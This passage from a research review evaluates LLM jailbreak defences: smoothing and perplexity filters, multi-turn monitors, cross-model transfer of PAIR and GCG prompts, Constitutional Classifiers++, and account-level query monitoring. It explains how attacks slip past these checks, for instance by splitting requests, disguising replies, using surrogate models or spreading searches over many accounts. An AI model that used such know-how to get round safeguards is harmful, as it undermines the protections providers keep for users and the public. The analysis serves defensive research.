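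| Defence | How it treats the prompt | Average success rate | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.3% | 24% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM | Changes random characters in ten copies | 15.2% | 38% | 49% |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletes text from the end and runs a safety filter on what remains | 13.2% | 20% | 43% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hides 30% of the tokens and has the model fill them in | 10.7% | 36% | 28% |
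| Semantic Smoothing | Paraphrases, summarises or otherwise rewrites seven copies | 16.0% | 32% | 62.5% |
| Perplexity filter | Looks for improbable text | 11.5% | 11% | 52% |

The perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. The records cover only 100 distinct prompts, each repeated for six models and five thresholds. Still, the result is clear, and Alon and Kamfonas had warned that their method fails on prompts written by people.

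The other defences fail for related reasons. Erase-and-Check can guarantee that it detects a harmful request with a short suffix attached, because one of its deletions removes exactly that suffix. In these prompts the whole text carries the request, and the success rate was 13.16% whether the defence deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the tokens. Semantic Smoothing rewords a prompt but keeps its meaning, so it does little against attacks that rely on meaning. Self-Denoised Smoothing asks the model to restore fluent text from fragments of the prompt, which most naturally reproduces the jailbreak.

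Pratap and colleagues also conclude that the defences sometimes make models less safe, because the success rate rose in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence, but their data give reasons to doubt this. Erase-and-Check and the perplexity filter can only block prompts, so neither should ever raise the success rate. Yet DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 0% to 11% with Erase-and-Check, and Gemma 4's rose from 0% to 5% with a perplexity filter that never flagged anything. Random variation or differences in set-up can therefore shift a result by several points. The largest increase, 14 points for Phi-4 with SmoothLLM, has a p-value of about 0.03 with no correction for the 30 comparisons, and chance alone would likely produce about one result that extreme.

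The sixth defence monitors a conversation for requests that an attacker has split into harmless-looking steps. After turn i, it updates a running total

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ)

where ℓᵢ is positive if the turn looks more like part of an attack than like ordinary conversation, and negative if it looks less like one. The monitor raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold. In 6,000 four-turn conversations, 2,526 ended in a jailbreak, and the monitor missed 87.9% of these. It raised an alarm in 12.1% of the successful attacks and in 15.1% of the other conversations. If each turn looks harmless, every ℓᵢ is close to zero or below it, and adding them up doesn't help.

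An earlier test of this kind of monitor reported a 93% success rate on its own benchmark. Pratap and colleagues chose the running total themselves because the original work didn't specify one. They also pooled results from a keyword scorer and a language-model scorer. The 15.1% also appears to include failed attacks, which a monitor should flag.

The audit's attacker didn't know which defence was in place and didn't adapt to it, so a determined attacker might do even better. But the audit didn't test classifiers that read the model's reply. It also used publicly circulating prompts, so its results apply only indirectly to prompts that PAIR or an agent system would write.

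### Transfer between models

A prompt transfers if an attacker finds it on one model and it also works on another. Chao and colleagues took prompts that had worked on Vicuna and GPT-4 and tried them on other models.

| Attack and source model | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Llama-2 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, from GPT-4 | 71% | 65% | – | 44% | 2% | 2% |
| PAIR, from Vicuna | – | 52% | 27% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
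| GCG, from Vicuna | – | 57% | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The prompts PAIR wrote to jailbreak Vicuna also worked on GPT-4 in 27% of cases, compared with 4% for GCG's. Chao and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to the meaning of PAIR's prompts. They argue that models learn from similar text, so a prompt that works through its meaning exploits a weakness that many models share. But GCG did slightly better on GPT-3.5, and neither attack transferred to the models with the strongest safety training.

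Later evidence partly supports the explanation. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, studied a related attack, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. They took GCG strings that worked on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tried them on seven other models. The strings worked 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Unreadable strings therefore seem to work much better within the model family they were optimised on.

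Hofer and colleagues didn't run the same transfer test with readable text, so their results don't show that it would have transferred better. Readability alone wasn't enough for an attack to succeed, since they found that readable instructions claiming special authority often worked on Qwen3-4B but largely failed on GPT-5, where subtler approaches worked.

Xu and colleagues compared 13 attacks by writing prompts for four source models and trying them on three others. PAIR's prompts worked 28% of the time and PAP's persuasive rewrites 36%. But GPTFuzzer, which varies readable templates, worked only 8% of the time, and an attack that uses ciphers 4%. LLM-Adaptive, which combines a hand-written template with a token-level search, had the highest success rate, at 43%. Its readable template may be what transfers, so this result doesn't show whether readable prompts transfer better. PAIR's prompts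 worked more often on the new models than on the models they were written for, probably because some of the source models were harder to attack.

Similarity between the two models explains some of these differences. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models, ten times each. They also took 10,000 harmless prompts and listed, for each prompt, the 100 others that a model represents most similarly. They measured the similarity of two models by how much their lists overlapped. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Jailbreaks transferred well between all very similar pairs, and between some dissimilar pairs too.

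Angell and colleagues then changed the similarity directly by training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions, which raised the similarity in one pair from 0.28 to 0.42. Both GCG suffixes and existing jailbreaks found on the imitating model then worked more often on the model it had imitated. The suffixes were as unreadable as before, so readability can't explain the improvement. The same effect may account for GCG's good result on GPT-3.5, since Vicuna's developers trained it on people's conversations with ChatGPT.

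Two other studies point to further causes. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that suffixes transfer more often if they push a model's activations further from the direction associated with refusal. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) optimised attacks directly in one model's embedding space and found that they mostly failed on other models, even when the models' internal states had the same number of dimensions. Text attacks have the advantage that every model accepts text, but meaningless suffixes share this advantage with readable sentences.

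Readability probably helps a prompt transfer, but the strength of the jailbreak and the similarity of the source and target models also matter. The difference between 27% and 4% comes from one source model and one target, both from 2024 or earlier, so it is a poor guide to how much readability helps in general.

### Defences that judge meaning

Developers can run an attack, collect the prompts that worked and train the model to refuse them. The protection depends on which attacks they choose. R2D2's training stopped GCG's suffixes but hardly any of PAIR's attacks. Attacks like PAIR can supply readable examples with little compute, but a model trained on them may still fail on a style of prompt that the attacker model never produced.

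A classifier can also screen prompts before the model answers. Xu and colleagues measured how much several defences reduced the success of PAIR and LLM-Adaptive on two open models. A reduction of 100% means that no attacks worked any more, and 0% means that the defence made no difference.

| Defence | PAIR, Mistral 7B | PAIR, Llama 3 8B | LLM-Adaptive, Mistral 7B | LLM-Adaptive, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
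| Safety reminder in the model's instructions | 15% | 78% | 16% | 96% |
| Llama Guard, reading the prompt | 25% | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| Extra safety training (CircuitBreaker) | 47% | 76% | 90% | 90% |
| Classifier on hidden states | 96% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

Llama Guard stopped almost every LLM-Adaptive prompt but few or none of PAIR's. Evidently, a harmless-looking frame can still mislead a classifier based on meaning. The classifier on hidden states did far better, but it was much weaker against an attack that leads up to a request over several turns, reducing that attack's success by only 32% on Mistral and 46% on Llama. As with the probes discussed earlier, some of the classifier's accuracy may come from recognising the style of particular attacks.

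### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen both prompts and replies. Anthropic generates their training examples from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what is allowed. These classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38%.

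The first version of Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply, and neither saw both. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers exploited this gap. Some split a request into scattered, harmless-looking pieces, and others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent without the prompt. Such tricks can make the answer worse. Two attacks of this general kind cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. The gap between these results suggests that an attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

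The new system, published in January 2026, replaces the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply in the context of the prompt while the model is still writing. A polite and fluent prompt gains little if the reply, read alongside it, is plainly harmful. The drawback is cost, since a fairly large model has to read everything. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this cost by screening in two stages:

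1. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the protected model's own activations, scores every exchange as the model writes.
2. If the score passes a threshold, an exchange classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too. The system then combines the two scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

About 5.5% of traffic reaches the second stage, and the probe itself adds almost no cost.

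Training such a probe is awkward because each example has one label for the whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. A harmful reply may start with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would teach the probe to suspect those too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's scores over 16 tokens, giving z̄ₜ at token t, and weight each token's contribution to the training loss by

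wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ)/Σⱼ exp(z̄ⱼ/τ)

where τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. The harmless opening of a harmful reply has low scores and so hardly counts. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets a large weight and a large penalty. The averaging keeps a single odd token from triggering an alarm.

The researchers paid people to attack four versions of the system. They recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

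| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Refusal rate on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system's savings in computation and refusals are large and well supported. Anthropic reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation of Claude Opus 4. In a month-long trial alongside the live service, it refused 0.05% of exchanges with Claude Sonnet 4.5, slightly more than the two middle versions but far less than the original system's 0.38%.

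The evidence on robustness is weaker because there were few successes. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. All three newer systems had lower rates than the first, which makes a real improvement likely, but the data are too sparse to rank the three. The rewards and questions also changed between some of the tests.

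Paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. They had also found none for the two-stage version without the probe, but experts outside the programme later found one, with considerable effort and automated tools. A paid test that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none is possible.

### Monitoring across queries

A classifier that judges each exchange separately gives an attacker a new chance with every query, which iterative search depends on. PAIR sends up to 90 prompts for a single request, all on the same subject, and against a well-defended model nearly all of them fail. Each prompt may look unremarkable alone, but together they form a pattern few ordinary users would produce.

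If each attempt succeeds independently with probability c, the attacker fails (1 − c)/c times on average before the first success, which is 19 times when c is 5% and 199 times when c is 0.5%. A stronger defence lowers c, so it also makes the search easier to notice.

Suppose the provider detects every failed attempt and closes the account after ten. The chance of a jailbreak before then is

1 − (1 − c)¹⁰

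or 40% when c is 5% and about 5% when c is 0.5%. Without the limit, a persistent attacker would eventually succeed in both cases. Monitoring and classifiers are thus worth more together than either is alone.

False alarms are harder to manage because they are not independent. If they were, at a rate of 0.05%, only about one in 5,800 accounts with 1,000 harmless exchanges would get five or more. But a biologist who works on dangerous microbes may trigger them every day, and a safety researcher may send exactly the prompts that an attacker would. A provider needs a way to tell such users from attackers before it closes accounts.

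An attacker can also divide the search among several accounts. With 20 accounts and the same limit on each, the chance of success at c = 0.5% rises from 5% to 63%. To prevent this, the provider has to recognise that the accounts belong to the same attacker, for example by noticing that they send closely related prompts. That requires it to keep and compare users' conversations, which reduces their privacy.

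Other attacks give the provider little to detect. PAIR often succeeds against an easy target on the first or second attempt. An attacker who searches on a surrogate model makes most of the failed attempts where the provider can't see them. Angell and colleagues' imitation training sends the target many queries, but all of them are harmless. Nobody monitors a model that the attacker runs on private hardware.

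The audit's conversation monitor combines evidence from many messages, such as refused or blocked prompts, but a request split into innocent questions may give it none. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute described an automated attack that beat deployed classifiers, and its researchers recommended monitoring across queries in response.

### How robust deployed models are

By the time of GPT-5, the institute's testers had jailbroken every model they tried, but *State of Jailbreaks* reports that the time they needed varied with the type of request and the company. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Across companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

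The difference between subjects reflects where companies have concentrated their effort. Classifiers such as Anthropic's cover a few of the most dangerous subjects, and elsewhere the main defence is the model's own refusals. This also explains why a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model, can describe strong protection while users post the model's harmful replies online within days. According to the talk, most of the improvement in safeguards came from this targeted effort.

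Results were also uneven in the 2026 tests described earlier. Timm and colleagues found many universal jailbreaks for some flagship models but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. In Franco's tests, however, TAP still worked on a small share of requests to Fable 5 and 5.1. Developers have since released newer models, which may be harder or easier to attack.

A low average success rate can also hide many weak points. When Hofer and colleagues used TAP to write hidden instructions for GPT-5, only 4.7% of attempts worked. But the successes were spread over 30% of the task combinations tested, so an attacker who could keep trying would have succeeded on far more than 4.7% of them.
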